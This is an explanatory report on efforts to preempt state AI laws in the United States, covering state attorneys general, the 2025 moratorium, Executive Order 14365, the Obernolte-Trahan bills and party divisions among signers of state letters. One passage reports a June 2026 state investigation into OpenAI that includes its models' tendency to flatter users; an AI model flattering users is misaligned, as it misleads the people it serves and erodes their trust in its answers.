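# State attorneys general and federal preemption of state AI laws

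## What preemption is and how it came to be proposed for AI

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In the United States, both levels of government regulate business, and the federal rule prevails when their rules conflict. Since May 2025, the White House, much of the AI industry and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. State attorneys general enforce many of those laws, and large numbers of them, from both parties, have opposed the effort. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any such preemption measure.

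### What a state attorney general does

Every state has an attorney general, who gives legal advice to the state government and represents the state in court. In nearly every state, the attorney general can also prosecute violations of state law. According to Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?* (2020), voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The legislature chooses the attorney general in Maine, and the state supreme court does so in Tennessee. Governors appoint the attorney general in the other five states, which the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) lists as Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming.

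Elected attorneys general have a good deal of independence. According to MultiState's *AG 101*, they answer to voters and can pursue their own agendas, while appointed ones answer to whoever appointed them. But state legislatures can reduce the office's powers, as Indiana did in 2023 when it barred its attorney general from collecting contingency fees when using outside lawyers.

Consumer protection is the part of an attorney general's job that matters most for AI. State laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP statutes) forbid misleading or abusive conduct toward consumers in broad terms that do not mention any technology. The law firm Troutman (2026) observed that attorneys general are using these statutes against AI products without waiting for AI legislation, and that they look hardest at products sold as substitutes for licensed professionals. Another firm, Benesch,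 lists further legal tools, including civil rights law, data privacy and biometric law, and the power to sue on behalf of a state's residents (*parens patriae* authority).

In an early example from September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI works with hospitals' electronic health records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate at which its software made serious factual errors) of less than one in 100,000, and Paxton's office alleged that the figure was probably wrong. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy. Texas had no general AI statute at the time, and Paxton relied on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* described the settlement as the state's first of its kind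 with a generative AI company.

A commentary in Lawfare calls UDAP statutes "technology agnostic" and argues that they protect consumers without directly slowing AI research. That is fair, but the statutes mostly apply after a company has misled or harmed someone. They do not ordinarily require a developer to publish a safety plan or report a near miss. To impose such duties, a state needs a law written for AI, such as the transparency act for advanced models that California passed in September 2025. Laws written for AI are the main target of the preemption campaign, although a broadly worded federal ban could reach UDAP statutes too.

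Attorneys general act together through several bodies. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) is nonpartisan and includes attorneys general of both parties. Its name appears on many joint letters to Congress, but the law firm Kelley Drye points out that attorneys general and their staffs write the letters, and that other offices then choose whether to sign. A NAAG letter therefore commits only its signatories. The Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) and the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) are campaign organizations that raise money to elect attorneys general of their own party. They may accept unlimited donations, including from companies.

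### Kinds of preemption

The legal basis of preemption is the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption is *express* when Congress includes a provision in a statute that overrides state law. It is *implied* when the statute contains no such provision but a court finds that state and federal law conflict, because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Courts occasionally go further and hold that federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate it.

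Express preemption can limit states to different degrees. A *federal floor* sets a national minimum but lets states be stricter. A *federal ceiling* sets a national standard that states may not exceed. A *moratorium* bans states from making or enforcing their own laws for a set period, with or without federal rules to replace them.

Suppose that a state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within three days. Its fate depends on what Congress does.

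| Action by Congress | Effect on the state's three-day rule |
|---|---|
| None | The rule stays in force. |
| A moratorium without federal rules | The state cannot enforce the rule until the moratorium ends. Meanwhile developers have no enforceable duty to report. |
| A federal floor of 15 days | The rule stays in force, because it is stricter than the national minimum. |
| A federal ceiling of 15 days | The rule falls. Developers have 15 days everywhere. |
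| A 15-day federal rule with no provision on state law | A court decides. A developer can obey both rules by reporting within three days, so the state rule probably survives unless the court finds that it obstructs Congress's purpose. |

Even when Congress sets a ceiling that state rules may not exceed, it can let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard in court alongside federal agencies, an arrangement called concurrent enforcement. Much of the later bargaining over AI depends on this distinction between who sets a rule and who may sue to enforce it.

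Congress is the actor in every row of the table. A federal agency can preempt state law only with authority that Congress has given it, and a president's order to the executive branch does not by itself repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC bases its opposition on this point, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). This is why supporters of preemption have repeatedly tried to get a provision through Congress.

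### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The first and broadest attempt came in May 2025, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, put a moratorium into the budget bill that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined automated decision systems broadly enough to include software that uses statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision. That would include many tools for screening tenants or job applicants.

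Under exceptions in the House text, states could keep laws that made AI easier to deploy and could apply general laws to AI on the same terms as to comparable technology. On a plain reading, the second exception would have allowed the Texas action against Pieces. Statutes like California's, which place duties specifically on AI developers, would have become unenforceable. The ban came with no federal rules, so in the table's terms it was a moratorium with nothing in place of the state laws.

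The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the whole bill.

In the Senate, the provision ran into a procedural problem. Republican leaders were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority, without the 60 votes otherwise needed to end debate. Senate rules exclude provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws has little. Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States would have to refrain from enforcing their AI laws to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program,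 which had $42.45 billion for extending internet access. After objections, Cruz said the condition would apply only to $500 million in new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put the $42.45 billion program at risk.

Cruz argued that state regulation would hold back the market (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected. Several Republican senators also broke with their leadership, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn was defending a Tennessee law that protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices.

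At the end of June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness, if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition could nullify the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

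People on the states' side have cited that vote ever since. It shows that the moratorium had lost the votes it needed, but it is a less reliable measure of senators' opinions, because Cruz himself and others who had been ready to pass the provision days earlier voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Not all of the moratorium's opponents were against preemption. Blackburn's stated objection was to blocking the states before Congress had passed protections of its own, which leaves room for a federal standard that replaces state law.

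### The defense bill

The administration kept pursuing its aim after the vote. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed withholding some broadband funding from states with "burdensome" AI laws, but Quinlan noted that the administration had not acted on the threat by November. That month Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Because Congress passes the bill every year, members often attach measures that might fail on their own.

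Trump endorsed the plan in a social media post on 18 November, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". "Patchwork" has become the usual word among supporters of preemption for differing state laws that a company must follow at the same time. The proposal's contents are hard to establish. House leaders had released no text when Quinlan wrote, and Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, described it as another ten-year block. The single standard Trump asked for would need federal rules, which the moratorium had lacked.

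Opposition again came from both parties. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the measure "a poison pill". Attorneys general sent Congress a bipartisan letter against it, which JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* summarized. Among Republicans, Hawley and Greene again spoke out against it, as did Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the measure had nothing to do with defense. Walter also noted that John Thune and Mike Johnson, the Republican leaders of the Senate and House, were giving it little public support.

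On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said supporters were looking for other places to put it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) presented this as a defeat for a coalition of technology companies and for White House AI adviser David Sacks. The compromise text of the bill appeared on 7 December, and MeriTalk reported that it left preemption out. Trump signed the bill on 18 December.

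By then Trump had taken another route, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directs federal agencies to challenge or discourage state AI laws. Republicans continued to quarrel after it was signed. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president about preemption (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*).

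### The position in December 2026

New proposals followed in 2026, but none has become law. One, a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

The outgoing Congress still has a defense bill to finish. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, highlighted autonomous weapons, the purchase of AI systems and adversaries' AI capabilities as subjects of the AI provisions in the committee drafts, but not preemption of state law. This gives the states only limited reassurance, because the 2025 attempt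 came during the final negotiations, long after the committees had finished drafting.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, 2026, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*) and will take control in January 2027. Ken Paxton, the Republican Texas attorney general who had brought the Pieces case, lost his Senate race.

The new majority wants to legislate on AI. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for Democratic leader to prepare a "day-one plan" for regulation, with outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules for holding companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He did not say in the letter whether these rules should replace state law. That question will remain under the new majority. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects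 that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

Any such standard needs Republican support. Hickenlooper said Democrats would likely hold up to 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on an ordinary bill. Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in a full Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the promised veto as an opening for light regulation that both sides could accept.

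## The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies sell the same products in every state and should follow one set of rules. They disagree about how long preemption should last and which federal duties companies should accept in return.

### The main arguments

More than 40 organizations made the case for one national standard in a letter sent to Congress on 28 January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories include free-market groups such as the R Street Institute and three technology trade associations: NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Trump had given similar reasons seven weeks earlier in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

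Much of the case rests on interstate commerce. The signatories point out that AI systems operate across state borders, and Trump complained in the order that some states regulate conduct outside their borders. Since the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, this is a good argument for federal authority to set AI rules, but it does not settle whether states should lose the power to add stricter ones.

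The signatories' economic argument is that state regulation protects established companies from competition, because a large firm can absorb the cost of following many different laws but a start-up may not be able to. They also expect companies to pass the costs on to customers. The argument about start-ups applies to some laws more than others. California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, applies to start-ups and large companies alike. But the state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so removing those duties would save a start-up very little.

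Supporters also object to the influence of large states. According to the signatories, a few states could set standards for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for those states' legislators. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said at the order's signing that state legislatures had more than 1,000 AI bills before them and had passed over 100, with a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, called the first figure "much repeated but disputed". On Sacks's numbers, about one bill in ten had passed. Trump said at the same ceremony that companies could not seek "50 different approvals from 50 different states". The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and do not require approval before a release.

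The complaint that large states set rules for the whole country weakens the complaint about a patchwork. If developers follow California's rules everywhere, they already have something close to a single standard, and the remaining objection is that California wrote it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the transparency requirements in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as substantially identical. However, California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

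The national security argument is that delay helps foreign competitors, above all China. Trump wrote in the order that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The coalition also warned of a disadvantage against global competitors. Neither the order nor the coalition's letter contains an example of a state law that has slowed an American developer.

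Bullock, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, offers a stronger argument for federal rules. He thinks states lack the staff and expertise to oversee the most advanced developers, and he sees this weakness in their laws. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety plan that Bullock considers cursory. Illinois requires audits but lets developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to be lenient. A federal agency could license the auditors and set minimum standards for the plans. Bullock still opposes broad preemption, because it would block laws that states may need as AI's risks grow and could lock in a federal framework that later proves inadequate.

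Supporters of preemption have not agreed on how long it should last. Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years. The January coalition asked for a "limited period" while Congress writes a national framework, but did not specify the number of years. It stressed that existing general laws would still apply. Trump's order calls for a national standard that forbids conflicting state laws, with no end date.

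### Executive Order 14365

Trump presented the order as a temporary measure until Congress acts. It directs federal officials to pressure states through lawsuits, grants and agency rules.

| Who acts | Deadline | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | Create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws |
| Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify laws for the task force to consider |
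| Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money |
| Agencies that award discretionary grants | None | Decide whether they can attach similar conditions |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | Begin considering a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws |
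| White House AI and science advisers | None | Recommend preemption legislation to Congress |

Much of this depends on the Commerce list, which determines which states lose broadband money and triggers the FCC's deadline. The order does not define "onerous", but the list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Justice Department's task force can sue without waiting for the list, on the ground that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

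The broadband condition resembles Cruz's Senate version of the moratorium. It applies to "non-deployment funds", the broadband program money that does not pay for building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. For other grants, agencies may consider requiring a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. The state would not have to repeal the law, but companies could ignore it until the grant ended.

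The instruction to the FTC relies on an unusual legal theory. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a state law against discrimination required an AI model to replace an accurate answer with a false one, a company that obeyed it would be deceiving its users. The company could not obey both laws, so the federal one would prevail. The theory works only if a state law does require false answers. Trump's example was Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination, but the order claims only that the ban "may" have that effect. The FTC did not seek comment on a proposed statement until July 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported.

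The order also says the White House should not ask Congress to preempt state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' purchase and use of AI. The advisers may add other topics. These exceptions limit only the recommendation to Congress. The order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one, although Sacks said of such laws at the signing, "we're not pushing back on that".

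### The White House framework

The White House published its recommendations, which have no legal force, on 20 March 2026. They cover seven policy areas, and one of their aims is to preempt certain state laws (Mayer Brown, *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 2026). Their other priorities include child safety, free speech and workforce training, and they include warnings against vague standards and "open-ended liability" for companies (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

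The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome, but to let states keep their traditional powers over fraud, child protection and consumer protection. The proposal is narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but which state laws survive would depend on the wording of a bill, since a law on chatbots for children could count both as child protection and as a burden on AI developers.

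Two days before the framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and her proposal to repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over users' posts.

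By June the administration had become more willing to oversee advanced AI. Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock argued that such improvised decisions made legislation urgent. But the White House still wanted preemption and remained skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

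### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Under the draft, states would give up laws on AI development for three years, and in exchange the largest developers would accept federal safety duties. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back a federal bill, according to Bullock.

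The federal duties draw heavily on state law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks and hire federally licensed auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the threshold for a catastrophic risk as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A wider group of frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced imminent death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

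The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would run the system. Congress would authorize $100 million a year for the center, compared with its current $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and could sue under the federal law, an example of concurrent enforcement.

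In return, the draft would block any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or modifying the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate the sale and use of AI. They would also keep general laws, such as civil rights and privacy statutes, and people could still bring product liability claims.

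Three examples show how hard that line would be to draw.

The draft would preempt SB 53, California's transparency act for advanced models. The act directly regulates how developers prepare for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, along with the New York and Illinois frontier laws, because similar duties would continue under federal law. Roll Call noted that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. The change for Californians would be modest at first, since the reporting deadlines match. A longer deadline would replace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, and no state could tighten its rules as the technology changed.

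**Colorado's law on automated decisions** is harder to classify. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act with SB 189, a milder law based on notices. A rule that employers must tell applicants they use AI to screen them would concern use, so it should survive preemption, but a rule that developers must document a system before release might not. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* warns that many state laws combine the two kinds of duty. Bullock expects that the draft would almost certainly preempt SB 189.

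A state ban on offering or using AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, should survive preemption because it concerns deployment. A ban on building a model for that purpose would probably be preempted. Texas already forbids developing AI with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes, and Bullock counts that law among those the draft would preempt.

Careful wording might not protect a state law from preemption. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of certain pork, and the Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already governed. By the same reasoning, a nudification ban would be at risk if a company could comply only by retraining its model, and safer if the company could comply by blocking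 users' requests or withdrawing the app.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that the draft would turn existing state standards into a federal ceiling just as new harms were emerging. Bullock made a similar point about the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, which he considered more important than existing ones. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

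Other critics disliked what the states would get in return. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the leaders of two unions called the bill a giveaway to the industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, which had signed the January letter in favor of preemption, complained that the audits could expose trade secrets. Its objection shows that duties strong enough to win over safety groups may drive away such a bill's industry supporters.

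The sponsors replied that they had released a draft to invite criticism. Trahan's office argued that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject, and that enforcement by state attorneys general would mean the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". However, the Washington Examiner reported that the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own.

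The sponsors then narrowed the bill and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. State laws on AI use and the protection of minors would survive, so Colorado's law and most nudification bans would be much safer than under the June draft. Even Texas's ban on developing deepfake systems appears to fall outside the areas the bill covers.

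The bill also gained stronger federal powers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations. But the limit on state lawsuits remained. A federal suit over an audit violation would pause a state attorney general's case about the same violation, according to the bill text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The state could resume its case only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding its merits.

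In a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, said the criticism had produced a better bill with uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state" patchwork. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption". That would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. It would answer Carson's main objection but give up much of the uniformity that supporters of preemption want, because companies could still face stricter rules that vary by state.

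### The trade for child online safety

While the House sponsors were collecting comments in June, the White House separately offered Congress its support for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors, in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws. Blackburn led the talks, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), citing Axios. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the package also included federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Free speech groups objected.

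The trade made political sense because child safety had more support in Congress than preemption did. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. But the negotiators had published no text by 12 June, so outsiders could not tell which state laws they were prepared to give up.

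That day a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, demanded documents about advertising, health data, minors and the tendency of the company's models to flatter users. An exception for consumer protection would probably let states keep asking about advertising. But if Congress also barred states from regulating how AI models behave, OpenAI could argue that states had no right to ask about the flattery.

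## The attorneys general's case for state authority, and how they divide by party

State attorneys general have made their case against preemption mostly in joint letters. Forty, including 15 Republicans, signed the first on 16 May 2025, six days before the House passed the ten-year moratorium. When 26 attorneys general wrote to Congress about AI in September 2026, only one was a Republican.

### The arguments in the letters

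Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, and two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, led the May letter. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), Skrmetti said that state and federal efforts combined had been "barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech". He expected repeated violations of privacy, consumer protection and antitrust law without the states' involvement.

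The group's main complaint was that Congress would take away state protections and put nothing in their place. Skrmetti's office overstated this when it said AI would be left "entirely unregulated at any level". Under the House text, states could still have applied general laws to AI, and federal bans on fraud and discrimination would have remained. But states could not have enforced their rules requiring some chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and no federal rule would have replaced them. The signers' point about timing is harder to answer. They expected new problems to arise, "many unforeseeable today", and the House text would have barred states from enforcing laws written to deal with them for ten years.

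In November 2025, when Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defense bill, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress again. Harm to children and older people was a main theme. They warned of scams that use deepfakes and cloned voices, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. JURIST also quoted their concern about "delusional generative AI outputs" that damage mental health. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, said in his office's *AG Sunday Joins Coalition Objecting to Federal Moratorium on State Regulation* that the state had already banned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and that his office was working to protect older residents from AI scams.

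Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, argued that states are well placed to deal with such cases because their offices are often the first to receive consumers' complaints and are close enough to spot new threats and respond quickly. Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* quotes his statement, which gives no figures on how fast states act. His claim about complaints is plausible for fraud but less convincing for the risks of the most advanced models, since a consumer is unlikely to notice a failed safety test inside a laboratory.

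The attorneys general also describe states as laboratories of democracy, which try different policies and let others learn from the results. *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), from Arizona and other states, traces the idea to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the 1932 Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. It lists enacted laws and unpassed bills on deepfakes, AI rent-setting, consumer scams and false endorsements. In its summary of the November letter, NAAG also cited the twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

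Brandeis wrote of experiments that a state could try without risk to the rest of the country. Supporters of preemption argue that AI laws don't meet this condition because a developer may follow California's rules everywhere. Both sides can cite Colorado's retreat from its 2024 discrimination law, since other states could learn from the mistake, but companies spent two years unsure what Colorado would finally require.

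In their December 2025 comment to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the attorneys general also objected that the term "AI" is broad, covering software already used in shopping sites, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. They argued that if a federal agency could override any state rule that touched AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. They also feared that companies would use AI as a defense against ordinary consumer protection cases. These are good reasons to define preemption narrowly, but they do not count against a federal law limited to the safety of advanced models.

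### Writing the rules and enforcing them

The attorneys general often argue both that states should be free to write AI laws and that attorneys general should be able to enforce whatever law exists, including a federal one. Congress could accept either claim and reject the other. The June 2026 Obernolte-Trahan draft, for example, paired limits on state law with enforcement by attorneys general.

Bonta's point about complaints mainly supports letting states enforce the law. If Californians report a new voice-cloning scam to his office, he needs the power to sue, but either a federal or a state statute could give him that power. The point about unforeseen problems supports letting states write laws, because an attorney general cannot use a federal statute against a harm it does not cover.

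Weiser separates the two claims more clearly than any of his colleagues. He helped lead the May letter but did not sign the November one, and wrote to congressional leaders himself. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he said the best framework would "in most areas, preempt state authority" and have state attorneys general enforce uniform federal standards, provided the federal rules were "robust and protective". In 2019, he had similarly called for a national privacy law that state attorneys general could enforce.

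Weiser shared some of the industry's concerns. He warned that state action could produce a "patchwork quilt" of obligations, and he cited Colorado's own law, which imposed costs on employers that used AI in hiring, as an example of a needless burden. Yet he thought the remedy for a bad state law was to improve it. He opposed a broad moratorium while Congress had no framework to replace state law, and said a moratorium could give companies immunity for harm they caused with AI. He also promised to sue if Trump withheld federal money from Colorado because of its law.

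A federal ceiling with concurrent enforcement would therefore satisfy Weiser in most areas, if the standard were strong enough. Many of his colleagues want more. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) lists two requirements for federal legislation: it must leave state AI regulation in force and give state attorneys general full authority to enforce the federal rules. Both come from the September 2026 letter, which Colorado also joined. Weiser may have changed his mind, or accepted a joint text that went further than he would have alone.

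### Who signed

The letters and formal comments had the following signers. The Democratic column includes the attorney general of the District of Columbia.

| Date | Recipient | Total | Democrats | Republicans | Territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | Congress | 40 | 23 | 15 | 2 |
| 25 November 2025 | Congress | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |
| 17 December 2025 | FCC, on wired networks | 23 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
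| 15 January 2026 | FCC, on wireless networks | 19 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 31 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 September 2026 | Congress | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |

Insurance Journal (2025) carried a Reuters story that counted 35 states and the District of Columbia as signatories to the November letter, but NAAG's list has 32 states, the District and three territories. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) named 21 participants in the July comment, including Minnesota, but Ellison's signature is missing.

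Every Democratic state attorney general signed the letters to Congress in May 2025 and September 2026, and all but Weiser signed in November 2025. Republican support fell from just over half (15 of 28) in May 2025 to 11 of 28 in November 2025 and one of 27 in September 2026.

### Why Republican support fell

Changes in office explain very little. Virginia's was the only attorney general's office to pass from a Republican who signed the May 2025 letter to a Democrat by September 2026. The Republican, Jason Miyares, lost his seat in November 2025 to Jay Jones, who joined the September 2026 letter. Miyares was still in office at the time of the November 2025 letter but did not sign it.

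The Republican attorneys general of Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia signed the May letter but not the November one, while Idaho's Republican attorney general signed for the first time. Both letters mainly asked Congress to reject a moratorium. But a week before the November letter, Trump had publicly demanded a single federal standard. His demand may have made some Republicans reluctant to sign, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

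Republican support fell most sharply over the next three weeks. Eleven Republicans signed the November letter to Congress, but only those from Tennessee and Utah joined the December comment to the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. The number of Democrats went from 22 to 21. The FCC had asked in September whether state AI laws were obstructing telecommunications services, so the signers were now opposing an agency led by Trump's appointee, six days after Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The drop is good evidence that the recipient mattered, although some offices may simply have disliked the comment's legal arguments.

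Tennessee's was the only Republican-led office to join California and other states' *Reply Comments* (2026), the January filing on wireless networks. Utah had joined the first FCC comment but not this one, which may mean little, since Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog, found that the Democratic attorneys general of Arizona, the District of Columbia, New Mexico and Rhode Island did the same. By July, when the FTC sought comments on its theory that federal law could override some state AI laws, no Republican attorney general signed the states' comment.

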